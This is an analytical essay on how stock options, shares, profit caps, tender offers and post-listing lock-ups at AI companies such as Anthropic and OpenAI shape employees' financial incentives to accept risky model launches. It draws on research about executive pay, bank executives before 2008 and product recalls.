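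American tax law penalizes staff whose options are granted with a strike below the fair value of the shares, so a new hire's strike is usually close to that value. Private companies can often set it using an appraisal well below the price that investors pay, which already gives the new hire something to lose. If the company then grows quickly, the strike soon becomes small relative to the value of the shares, and the hire has more to lose.

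This has clearly happened at Anthropic. The average strike of $2.91 is only 3.5% of the offer price, which gives a threshold of 9.4%. Some recent hires could have much higher strikes, but not many. If more than 4.4% of the options had strikes of at least 80% of the offer price, the average would exceed $2.91 even if the rest had a strike of zero. Restricted stock units have no strike, so the ordinary 9.1% threshold applies to them.

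OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all equity holders now own the same type of traditional stock. Option payoffs are therefore a bigger concern at smaller AI startups, which commonly pay recent hires in options, than at the two companies whose staff have the most money at stake.

### Why option holders may still be cautious

So far, this arithmetic treats the employee as risk-neutral. Suppose instead that they have logarithmic utility, with $10 million of shares and $1 million elsewhere. They then gain from the launch when

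(1 − q) × ln(12) + q × ln(1) > ln(11),

with wealth in millions of dollars. The threshold is about 3.5%, well under half of the risk-neutral 9.1%.

The $1 million should arguably include what the employee could earn in another job. If future pay were worth $5 million to them today, the threshold would rise to 5.8%. An AI researcher whose skills are in demand can fall back on future pay as well as savings, provided that the disaster doesn't ruin the whole industry's job market.

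Options complicate this, because they make their holder's wealth more sensitive to the share price. Options worth $10 million with a strike price of 80% of the current share price are rights over $50 million of shares. If the share price rises or falls by 10%, their holder gains or loses $5 million, while someone with $10 million of shares gains or loses $1 million. If both employees have logarithmic utility and $1 million elsewhere, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%, the shareholder would pay about $46,000 to avoid the gamble and the option holder would pay about $1.2 million.

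In 2004, the economist Stephen Ross described two opposing effects of options on the holder's appetite for risk, which Shue and Townsend summarize in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017). The "convexity effect" makes risk attractive because the holder escapes losses below the strike price. The "magnification effect" makes risk unattractive because every movement in the share price has a larger effect on the holder's wealth. Theory alone can't determine which effect is stronger for a risk-averse person.

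The answer depends partly on the size of the possible loss. In the even gamble, the share price never falls below the strike, so the option holder suffers the magnified loss in full. A company-ending disaster takes the price to zero, but the option holder bears none of the fall below the strike, which is most of it. Suppose two employees each have $10 million of equity, one in options and the other in shares, and $1 million elsewhere. Both would lose $10 million in that disaster, but a successful launch would earn the option holder $5 million and the shareholder $1 million. Ignoring time value, the option holder would accept up to a 13.5% chance of disaster, and the shareholder up to 3.5%. With five years left on the options and the same pricing assumptions as in the table, the option holder's threshold is only about 4.8%. So options may make staff nervous about ordinary business risks and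 still leave them more willing than shareholders to accept a small chance of ruin.

*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) studies a risk-averse manager who is paid with an option on the assets they control and can keep adjusting how much risk to take. This manager takes less risk when given more options. Sometimes they take less risk than they would with their own money. But as the value of the assets falls toward zero, the risk they choose grows without limit.

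Carpenter's result suggests that options are most dangerous at a company in trouble. Suppose an AI startup's shares have fallen so far that an employee would have to pay $12 million to exercise options on shares now worth $10 million. The launch in the running example would raise the share price by 10%, which would still leave the options with no immediate value. A reckless plan with a 10% chance of doubling the share price and a 90% chance of destroying the company would be worth an average of $800,000 to an employee who had to exercise the options soon. The same plan would cost an owner of those shares an average of $8 million.

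Staff usually can't sell their options or buy protection against a fall in the share price. Billings (2019), in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*, notes that such options add to the wealth managers have tied up in one company, which can reduce their appetite for risk. The economists Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy argued in 2002 that restricted stock is a cheaper way than options to motivate risk-averse managers to raise the share price. If they are right, a company can motivate its managers without giving them the convex payoff of options.

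### Evidence from chief executives

Researchers can't easily learn how options affect risk-taking by comparing companies that grant many with companies that grant few. A board may choose option pay because the company has risky projects worth pursuing, and such a company would take more risks however it paid people.

Shue and Townsend dealt with this by looking for increases in option pay whose timing was close to random. They used data on chief executives of large and medium-sized American companies from 1992 to 2010. Many boards set option grants several years at a time. Under a fixed-value plan, an executive receives options worth the same amount each year, usually for two years, and then typically gets a raise when a new cycle starts. Because 90% of cycles were as long as the one before, they could use past cycles to predict when the next raise was due. In the predicted years, the value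 of new options grew by about 15% more than in other years, and the volatility of the company's shares rose.

Shue and Townsend's other test used fixed-number plans, which grant an executive the same number of options each year. If share prices rise across the industry, those options become more valuable even though the executive didn't cause the rise. An executive on a fixed-value plan in the same industry gets no such increase. Shue and Townsend compared how risk changed at companies with each type of plan after the same industry-wide price movements.

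Both tests gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. For the median company, that would take volatility from 29% a year to about 30%, a noticeable but modest change. In years when option pay was predicted to rise but didn't, risk did not rise significantly, so some other event in the company's calendar is unlikely to explain the result.

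Nearly half of the increase in volatility came from extra borrowing. Debt can make an AI company's shares more volatile without making its products more dangerous. Shue and Townsend found no clear effect on investment in research, equipment or acquisitions. The effect of options was about twice as large in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to take risks, but the samples were too small to show that the difference was real.

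The effect was also three to five times larger when new options made up a large share of an executive's total options. Long-serving AI staff who already hold many older options may therefore react much less to a new grant than recent hires would.

Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, studied a change in accounting rules and reached a less worrying conclusion. Until 2005, American companies could grant options with a strike equal to the current share price without reporting an expense. From December 2005, FAS 123R required them to report the options' fair value as an expense. The study estimates that options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. Boards gave more bonuses, restricted stock and long-term awards instead. Executives' pay became much less convex, but its overall sensitivity to the share price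 changed only modestly.

If convex pay drives risk-taking, these companies should have become more cautious. Hayes and colleagues found little evidence of this in the companies' investments, borrowing or share volatility. They concluded that the conventional view of options and risk "appears to be too simplistic".

Shue and Townsend object that the accounting change is a poor experiment. Companies that cut options tended to increase stock pay at the same time, which could also have changed executives' attitude to risk. Much of the new stock vested only if the company met a performance target, so it paid nothing below the target and more above it, much like an option. The rule also applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

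*The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* addresses the lack of a comparison group by studying hedging in the oil and gas industry. Producers can hedge by fixing the price of future output, which protects them if oil gets cheaper. After the rule change, companies that had paid their chief executives in options greatly increased their hedging relative to similar companies that had never used options or already counted them as an expense. This supports the view that convex pay had encouraged executives to leave their companies exposed.

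Product recalls are closer to a disaster that kills people than volatile shares or unhedged oil are. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame, who followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. They measured options as a share of each executive's pay over two years and counted recalls in the following year. Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them.

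*Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015) reports that the study counted only recalls of products that could harm someone's health, at least temporarily. The companies made food, drink, personal care products, medicines and medical devices. The researchers suggest that options lead executives to value aggressiveness over thoroughness, so mistakes in design or production get missed. This is plausible, but the study found only a correlation. A board that wants rapid growth might both grant many options and rush products to market, in which case the recalls would have happened under any pay plan.

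The effect was nearly absent among founders who ran their own companies, and weaker among long-serving executives. Morgenson suggests that such executives tend to own a lot of shares and to feel that their reputation depends on the company's conduct. If the same is true in AI, option pay is more worrying when it goes to hired executives than when it goes to founders such as Amodei.

Adam Wowak suggested that restricted stock might be safer than options because executives who own stock lose money when a risk goes wrong. But medical device companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes took longer to recall faulty devices, especially when the fault was severe. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* reports this pattern in 2,144 recalls at 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015.

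The delays also hurt shareholders, since share prices fell further after slow recalls than after prompt ones. Perhaps these executives hoped the problem would turn out to be minor and wanted to avoid a certain loss now. An AI executive who learns of a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale would face the same temptation, even with ordinary shares and no options.

These studies are mostly about chief executives, who can borrow money, cancel a hedge or order a recall. An engineer with the same kind of option can do none of these things. The studies are therefore better evidence of how option pay might affect launch decisions than of how it might affect the care ordinary staff take.

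### OpenAI's profit cap

An option removes losses and leaves gains unlimited. OpenAI once tried limiting the gains by capping the returns of investors and employees in the for-profit arm it created in 2019. It promised anything above the caps to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

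In the launch example, a cap matters only if it is below the $11 million the shares would be worth after a successful launch, so a cap of $1 billion would make no difference. If the shares were capped at $10.5 million, a successful launch would bring the employee $500,000 instead of $1 million, and the risk threshold would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%. If the shares had already reached the cap, the employee would gain nothing from the launch and would oppose any added risk of a company-ending disaster.

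Caps have a larger effect on gambles with enormous prizes. If a launch could multiply the company's value by ten, a risk-neutral employee without a cap would accept up to a 90% chance of losing everything. If a cap let them at most double their money, they would accept up to a 50% chance. Some people at AI companies expect their technology to transform the whole economy, so they may have prizes this large in mind.

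OpenAI's profit caps may have been too loose to matter much even before it dropped them. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 news reports indicating that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would more than double it every four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. The article also describes OpenAI as negotiating caps with its investors, but leaves unclear how employee equity fitted in.

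Fortune (2025) reported in May that OpenAI planned to remove the cap as part of its reorganization. Altman said that demand for AI tools was much greater than the company had expected and that easier access to capital would help it make acquisitions. The reorganization that October ended the capped-profit model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Investors and employees now share in any increase in OpenAI's value in proportion to the stock they own.

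Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues in an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute that capping owners' returns can make them care less about safety. In Weiss's view, profit-seeking owners support safety measures mainly because they expect those measures to make the company more valuable, for example by preventing lawsuits, reputational damage or hostile regulation. Owners with capped returns gain less from a more valuable company, so Weiss expects them to be less willing to give up profit now for higher profit later.

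Whether Weiss is right depends on the kind of disaster. Suppose the company is worth twice the amount at which the employee's payout reaches its cap. A contained disaster that lowers its value by 30% would cost the employee nothing, since the company would still be worth 1.4 times the amount needed for the full payout. In this case, the cap removes a financial reason for caution. But a disaster that ended the company would wipe out the employee's payout. The employee would gladly support spending $1 billion on testing to prevent it, because the nonprofit, which receives everything above the cap, would bear the cost.

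A cap also reduces the reward for waiting. An employee who will receive the same maximum payout in two years or in ten would rather have it in two, and may resist lengthy safety work. A cap that rises every year weakens this incentive to hurry, but it also lets the owners' possible gains grow again.

Weiss argues more persuasively that a startup that limits what its employees can earn will struggle to compete with companies that don't for the best researchers. He also doubts that caps would restrain large technology companies, which may invest for strategic reasons or profit through other deals with the startup. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, makes a related criticism of the whole approach. It argues that staff and business partners with large claims on future profits will push OpenAI and Anthropic to maximize those profits, whatever limits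 the companies place on shareholders.

Pay can also keep rising at the top, but more slowly. Dittmann, Yu and Zhang, in *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, calculate the contract that would serve shareholders best when a chief executive is risk-averse. It protects the executive from losses when the firm does badly, rewards risk in the middle range, and pays less for each further gain when the firm does very well. They compared the model with the contracts of 1,707 chief executives and found that it explained them much better than a standard model without incentives for risk-taking. But everyone other than shareholders should worry about the contract's protection against losses, since it is designed to serve shareholders.

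The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, still has a claim that resembles an option. After the reorganization it owned 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant, which gives it more shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price is then, the more shares it gets. Any disaster that keeps the price below that level makes the warrant worthless, however much damage it does. The Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so it has the most power to stop a dangerous launch, but it also has the most to gain from extraordinary success. However, its ordinary shares would lose their value in a disaster that ended the company, and its directors don't personally own the shares or the warrant.

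## Selling before the harm arrives

Options protect their holders from part of a loss, but an employee with ordinary shares can avoid all of it by selling in time. A successful launch may raise the share price within days, as investors see what the new model can do and how many customers want it, while the harm can take far longer to appear. Thieves might copy the model in its first year and use the copy in its third, or a flaw in software the model wrote might go unnoticed until someone exploits it. An employee who sells after the price rises and before the disaster keeps the gain and passes the loss to the buyer.

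### How a sale changes the threshold

Suppose that the launch in the running example raises the employee's $10 million to $11 million at once. The employee then sells a fraction f of the shares, before anyone knows whether a company-ending disaster will follow. The cash is safe, while the remaining shares become worthless with probability q. A risk-neutral employee gains from the launch when

f × $11 million + (1 − f) × (1 − q) × $11 million > $10 million,

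which simplifies to

q < 9.1% / (1 − f).

The threshold rises from 9.1% to about 18% for an employee who expects to sell half their shares, and to 91% for one who expects to sell 90%. An employee who sells more than ten-elevenths of the shares receives over $10 million in cash, and so gains financially even if disaster is certain.

Selling shifts the loss to the buyers without reducing the total. If q is 15% and the employee sells half the stake, the employee gains $175,000 on average from the launch, but the buyers, who paid $5.5 million for that half, lose $825,000 on average. Together they lose $650,000 on average, the same amount the employee would have lost by keeping everything.

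An employee who plans to sell half their shares next spring for an unrelated reason, such as buying a house, has the same incentive, as long as they already expect the sale when they decide whether to support the launch. If they sell in stages, f is the fraction they expect to have sold by the time the disaster happens. A slow disaster therefore deters staff less than a fast one of the same size.

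The formula also applies to contained disasters. If the disaster would leave the shares 30% below their original price, the risk-neutral threshold is 25% for someone who keeps all their shares and 50% for someone who sells half after the rise. The formula doesn't apply to extinction, because cash offers no protection against it. Selling after the launch would give the employee at most a few years to spend the money.

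The order of events matters a great deal. Suppose the employee sells half the shares before the launch, for $5 million. They gain from the launch if

$5 million + (1 − q) × $5.5 million > $10 million,

and the threshold is 9.1% again, as it is for a stake of any size. At q = 5%, the launch is worth an average of $225,000 to them, half of what it was worth when they owned all the shares.

### What buyers know

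The 18% threshold applies only if buyers pay the full $11 million price, as if no disaster were possible. Buyers who knew the probability of disaster, q, would pay less. If q were 15%, risk-neutral buyers would value the whole stake at $9.35 million after the launch, so the employee would have lost $650,000 on paper and couldn't avoid the loss by selling. If buyers are fully informed, the threshold is 9.1% no matter how much the employee sells.

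The table also gives an intermediate case, in which buyers think the chance of disaster is half what it really is.

| Fraction sold after the launch | Buyers ignore the risk | Buyers see half the risk | Buyers see all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 18% | 12.1% | 9.1% |
| 75% | 36% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 91% | 16.5% | 9.1% |

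Even half-informed buyers remove most of the effect of being able to sell early. It is hard to say how informed the buyers of AI shares are. Anthropic told them in its prospectus, in general terms, that its technology might cause a catastrophe, and some of them presumably paid less as a result. But they don't know how the next model behaved in the latest tests, while the staff who ran the tests do. Index funds buy the shares without assessing the risk, though other traders can still move the price.

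American law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, so an executive who has just read about a failed safety test may have to wait until the company discloses it before selling shares. But a general belief that AI is dangerous is not inside information, and an employee may sell because of it whenever the company's rules allow. Insiders can also schedule sales in advance, and a broker then carries them out whatever the insider learns later. Since 2023, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days between adopting such a schedule and the first sale, and other staff 30 days. These waits make it harder to sell on fresh bad news, but they don't stop insiders from selling before a harm that arrives two years after a launch.

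### Tender offers and buybacks

The Next Web reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have long restricted share transfers in their shareholder agreements. While both companies were private, staff who wanted to sell therefore depended on sales that their company arranged or approved.

OpenAI arranged sales more often. According to Wilson, by June 2026 it had completed at least eight in five years, and its employees received more than $9 billion from them. The $14 billion often cited as the amount staff took out of the two companies over the same five years overstates what employees received, because it includes sales by early investors.

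According to 财联社, OpenAI's sales grew from $1.5 billion in 2024 to $6.6 billion in October 2025, followed by the buyback of about $7 billion in August 2026. Adding the buyback to Wilson's figure brings the total for OpenAI's current and former staff to at least $16 billion.

These are huge sums for the people who received them, but small fractions of the company. The October sale covered 1.3% of OpenAI at its $500 billion valuation, and the August buyback 0.8%. If current and former staff owned a tenth of the company in August (a guess, since OpenAI doesn't publish the figure), they sold about 8% of their holdings in the buyback. In the launch example, that would raise the threshold only from 9.1% to 9.9%. The 8% is an average, and some people will have sold nothing while others sold most of what they had.

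Staff also sold only about two-thirds of the more than $10 billion in shares that OpenAI authorized them to sell in October. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in March, before counting the new money they put in, which suggests that the shares staff kept had risen by about 46% in five months.

The buyer can also affect the price staff get for their shares. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought staff shares in earlier sales, but in August the buyer was OpenAI. It knows more about the dangers of its own models than any outsider could, and could use that knowledge when pricing the shares. But the managers who set the price had reasons to be generous, because they wanted to keep their staff and were spending the company's money.

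A buyback also takes $7 billion out of OpenAI that victims of a later disaster could otherwise collect, whereas a sale to an outsider such as SoftBank leaves the company's cash unchanged. The $7 billion is small next to $852 billion, but cash is one of the few assets that would keep its value in a disaster that ended the company.

Anthropic held fewer share sales. It ran its first buyback in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion, and arranged another sale early in 2026. The company's value rose about twentyfold between the first buyback and the listing, partly because investors put in new money, so anyone who sold in 2025 missed a large gain on those shares.

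*Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July 2026 brokers saw almost no sellers, although private trades implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion. The hopeful argument depends on staff keeping their shares and so staying exposed to a disaster. But their reluctance to sell in July is weak evidence of how long they meant to stay exposed. Some of them couldn't sell without permission, and everyone knew that a listing was coming, after which selling would be easier and the price perhaps higher.

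### Anthropic's listing and lock-ups

Insiders usually can't sell for 180 days after a listing, and existing shareholders sold no shares in the 2026 offerings of SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, sold shares in its offering, and its staff could sell some of theirs from the first day of trading.

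Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 23,648,646 shares from selling stockholders, exactly seven times that number. The founders still hold roughly 240 million shares each, so they sold only about 1.4% of their stakes, but the proceeds are enough to keep them rich even if their remaining shares become worthless.

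The rest of the founders' shares stay locked up for longer. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, reported that the founders may sell up to 29% of their holdings after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results, expected around May 2027. A founder who expected to sell 29% after a successful launch, to buyers who ignored the risk, would have a threshold of 12.8%.

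Staff below the founders had more freedom to sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the main release dates and share counts from the prospectus, and Novaknown adds which groups can sell on several of those dates.

| Date | Shares released | Main group |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | up to 315 million | current and former staff, non-founder directors |
| December 15 | up to 303 million | larger holders |
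| January 5, 2027 | 303 million | larger holders |
| January 19 | 353 million | larger holders |
| February 2 | 353 million | larger holders |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | several, including staff |
| After first-quarter results | up to 29% of founders' holdings | founders |

The first release covered at most 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Novaknown reports that the staff's next release, after the annual results, is another 35%. Further releases follow later earnings reports until no shares are locked up, roughly a year after the listing.

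Suppose a launch had raised the share price by 10% just before the listing, and an employee whose whole stake had vested sold everything the rules allowed on each date. If a company-ending disaster struck in January, the employee would already have sold 10%, and the threshold would be 10.1%. If it struck just after the second installment, they would have sold 45%, and the threshold would be 16.5%. After the last installment, the employee could have sold everything and would have no financial reason to fear a disaster. Lock-ups protect new investors from a flood of shares, but they also keep staff exposed to whatever goes wrong in the first few months.

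At the offer price, the 315 million shares that staff and the others in their group could sell from the first day were worth $26 billion, more than the $14 billion estimate and OpenAI's August buyback combined. It is unknown how many they sold. MarketWatch notes that 857 million shares changed hands on the first day, but this includes every kind of seller, and ordinary employees don't have to report their trades. Directors and senior officers do have to report theirs, and Novaknown found that none of them had reported selling on the market by November 26. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought about $5 million of shares at the offer price.

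Even a complete list of sales would be hard to interpret, because staff have good ordinary reasons to sell. Someone who sold a tenth of a $10 million stake at the first trade of $111.50 received about $1.34 million. The same shares would have brought just under $1 million at the November 25 closing price of $82.79. By December 2 the price was back at $111.78, according to Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that Cerebras shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs. An employee with most of their wealth in one volatile stock should probably sell some of it even if they think a catastrophe is impossible.

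### What bank executives sold before 2008

The banking crisis of 2008 is the best-studied case of profits that came years before the harm. Banks made risky mortgages, packaged them into securities and booked the profits at once. Borrowers began to default in large numbers only in 2007.

When the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, their executives seemed to have lost heavily too. James Cayne, Bear Stearns' chairman, sold his remaining shares that March for about $61 million, down from a peak of nearly $1 billion the year before. Many commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the banks' risk-taking, since the people in charge had lost so much.

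Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann challenged this in a 2010 paper, *The Wages of Failure*, by counting what the executives had taken out before their firms collapsed. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion and those at Lehman about $1 billion, mostly from selling shares and the rest from cash bonuses. Their holdings at the start of the period had been worth roughly $800 million and $600 million respectively. So even if every share they still owned at the end had been worthless, both teams would still have made a large net gain over the period.

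Bebchuk and colleagues also found that the executives had sold more shares in the years before the collapse than they still held when it came. In the launch example, selling more than half after the rise would put the threshold above 18%. The comparison is imperfect because the executives sold throughout the period, and some sales came before the riskiest lending, which made their stakes smaller without raising the threshold. Bebchuk and colleagues argued that the payouts gave executives a reason to take excessive risks, but did not claim to have proved why the executives took them.

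The case of Angelo Mozilo, chief executive of the mortgage lender Countrywide, comes closer to showing what an executive knew when selling. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of making nearly $140 million from share sales in 2006 and 2007 while hiding the dangers of Countrywide's loans from investors. He had called one of the company's products "toxic" in internal emails. Mozilo sold under schedules arranged in advance, the same kind that AI executives can use, but the commission alleged that he already knew about the problems when he arranged the schedules. He settled in 2010 for $67.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Countrywide's new owner paid $20 million of that.

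### Chief executives who held on

Bear Stearns, Lehman and Countrywide are three of the worst cases, and most bank executives behaved differently. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz examined the chief executives of 95 American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011). At the end of 2006, the average chief executive held about $88 million of shares and options in the bank, more than eight times a year's pay. They found no sign that chief executives reduced their holdings ahead of the crisis or sold large amounts once it began. As a result, the chief executives lost an average of more than $30 million on their shares alone, though the median loss was about $5 million.

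This is good evidence against the idea that bank chiefs generally saw the crisis coming and sold their shares. But it also weakens the hopeful argument, because these executives had a great deal to lose and kept it at risk, yet many of their banks got into serious trouble. Banks whose chief executives had incentives more closely aligned with those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives most likely took risks that they believed were good for shareholders but that turned out badly.

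The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Bebchuk and colleagues add up executives' share sales since 2000, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz look mainly at what executives held just before the crisis. Cayne fits both accounts because he sold many shares over the years and still lost a fortune at the end. The researchers do disagree about whether the earlier payouts influenced the risks executives took. Sanjai Bhagat and Brian Bolton examined this question in a 2014 study of 14 of the largest American financial institutions. Their results mostly supported Bebchuk and colleagues, and Bhagat and Bolton doubted that the losses came from risks nobody had foreseen.

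The most relevant evidence on ordinary staff comes from a study of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tracked the homes these managers bought and sold. If the managers had known that a housing crash was coming, they should have sold their homes or at least put off buying. They did neither, and they timed the market no better than lawyers or financial analysts who worked on other things, so they apparently believed in the dangerous product they had built.

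AI lab staff may be different from bankers, since many of them talk openly about the danger. A banker who expects no crash has no reason to sell early, but a researcher who thinks a launch has a 5% chance of ending the company does, and knows that outside buyers may put the chance lower. So the bankers' failure to sell in time is weak evidence that AI staff would also keep their shares.

Other research suggests that an approaching sale can change how executives act. Companies usually set an executive's vesting dates several years in advance, so current events at the company can't explain when the shares vest. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in 2017 that investment, including research spending, grew more slowly when more of a chief executive's equity was about to vest. In 2018, Edmans and other colleagues found that companies also voluntarily released more good news in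 the months when their chief executive's shares vested. The news temporarily raised the share price, and the chief executives tended to sell soon afterward.

A model launch is this kind of optional good news, and a company can bring it forward by cutting a few weeks of testing. AI companies have had so few large staff share sales so far that it would be hard to tell a deliberate pattern from a coincidence. But Anthropic's share releases will now follow its earnings reports, so its managers will know well in advance when thousands of their colleagues are free to sell.

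### Whether cashing out makes staff careful

Defenders of tender offers can reply that selling shares makes staff freer to act on safety concerns. An engineer with $5 million in the bank can refuse to approve a launch, or resign over one, without worrying about the mortgage. If their whole fortune were still in shares, the same engineer might be afraid to anger the people who decide when they can sell.

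The reply is fairly strong when the sale comes before the launch. Selling half the stake halves what a risk-neutral employee gains from a launch. At the low levels of risk that staff probably have in mind for most launches, this weakens a reason to favor going ahead. Selling also lowers the extinction risk an employee would accept. With Jones's utility function at γ = 2, the employee with $10 million of shares would accept a 0.13% chance of extinction for the 10% gain, but only 0.07% after selling half, because the gain is halved while they would still lose their life in an extinction.

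Selling shares gives employees security that helps them stand up to a manager, but it can also make a cautious person more willing to risk a company-ending disaster, because they would have more left if the company collapsed. The employee who has $2 million outside the company and values every doubling of wealth equally has a threshold of 4.3% while holding all $10 million in shares. After selling half, they would still have $7 million if the company collapsed, and their threshold would rise to 7.0%.

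Selling shares also leaves staff with less reason to support safety work. The $1 billion of extra testing in the earlier calculation would protect an expected $100,000 of the original stake, but only $50,000 of what remains after the sale. A person who has sold everything is in the same position as the double who holds government debt, except for any new shares the company grants them.

Selling vested shares also does not free an employee from the company completely. If the company's value has risen severalfold since the grant, the unvested shares they would forfeit by resigning may be worth more than everything they have sold. Wilson describes tender offers as a way to keep staff who might otherwise leave in frustration. They may well do so, but a worried employee who stays for the next installment is not obviously freer to object than before.

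Most staff who have sold some shares will sell more. Suppose the employee with $2 million outside the company has sold half the original stake and expects to sell half the remaining shares after the next launch, to buyers who ignore the risk. The threshold is then 16.4%, nearly four times what it was before they sold anything.

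## What staff who hold equity say and do

The thresholds calculated so far show what an employee would gain or lose from a launch. But people don't always act on their financial interests, and sometimes act on them without noticing. Several people who hold Anthropic shares, or are about to receive them, have publicly discussed how far the shares might affect their judgment. On at least two occasions, hundreds of AI company staff have also acted together on questions that could affect the value of their shares.

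### A dispute about accepting Anthropic shares

In 2024, Adam Scholl pointed out in an online essay that AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. The equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. So almost everyone whose job is to warn that a model is dangerous could lose a great deal of money by doing so. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest, which companies could avoid by paying risk evaluators in cash.

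In the launch example, an evaluator with $10 million of shares who blocks a launch with a 5% chance of destroying the company gives up an average of $450,000. A warning that made the company stop building new models would cost the evaluator far more, because much of the share price depends on products that don't exist yet. Scholl's point fails only if the launch has more than a 9.1% chance of destroying the company, because blocking it would then save the evaluator money on average.

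Some readers saw an advantage in evaluators owning shares, because a warning is more believable when the person raising it stands to lose money, and colleagues may listen more readily to someone in the same position. The reader who set out this argument still favored cash. A company should act on a risk estimate because the estimate is good, regardless of what the evaluator stands to lose. An evaluator whose shares have affected their judgment may also see no reason to raise a warning.

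Scholl asked Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risk of AI taking over, why someone in his role felt comfortable taking equity at all. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he was leaving a large philanthropic funder to help design Claude's character. He put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary".

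Carlsmith conceded that when people with influence over a company's decisions hold its equity, choosing safety will cost them money, and leaving the AI race could cost them a lot. He thought this applied most strongly to the leadership, who have the most equity and influence. Equity could bias people's beliefs, for example when they evaluate a model's safety. It could also do harm without biasing anyone, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. He wrote that refusing the equity would remove much of the conflict, though a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

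He accepted it anyway, because the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to give money away, but he also mentioned security, freedom to change careers, helping his family and perhaps having children. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or watch its shares fall. He might give up the equity later if his influence grew or his view of the conflict changed.

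This answer is unusually candid, but the plan to reconsider has a weakness. By the time he decides whether the shares are distorting his judgment, he will have held them, or expected to receive them, for months or years. If the price has risen by then, giving them up will also cost him more.

Drake Thomas, then on Anthropic's pretraining team (the first and largest stage of building a model), defended holding equity more firmly. Thomas had made a legally binding pledge to give half of that equity to charity. Anthropic matches such gifts. For early employees, it adds three shares for every one given, on up to half of their equity. Later staff get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $10 million of shares pledges half, a 10% rise in the share price brings the employee $500,000 and the charities $2 million, assuming the match also grows with the price.

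Thomas argued that one person's shares hardly affect the conflict of interest, reasoning that other employees hold vastly more equity and plan to support similar causes. Without owning any shares, Thomas would still have had about 99% of the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The founders' pledges are worth about $111 billion at the offer price, so a 10% rise in the share price would add about $11 billion for charity, far more than any ordinary employee's gift.

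If Thomas is right, the double with $10 million in government debt would want the launch almost as much as the shareholder, as long as both cared mainly about those charities. But the shareholder would still have a conflict, and colleagues paid in cash would now have it too. The argument also applies only to money that people give away, and the half of the stake that an employee keeps is still a private interest.

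Thomas had other reasons for thinking that shares mattered little. Thomas didn't notice the equity having any influence when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly, and someone steered by its value would have tried harder than Thomas did to reduce their taxes. Friends, colleagues, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know seemed much stronger sources of bias. Even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably had ten times as much effect as the equity on how a person thought about AI.

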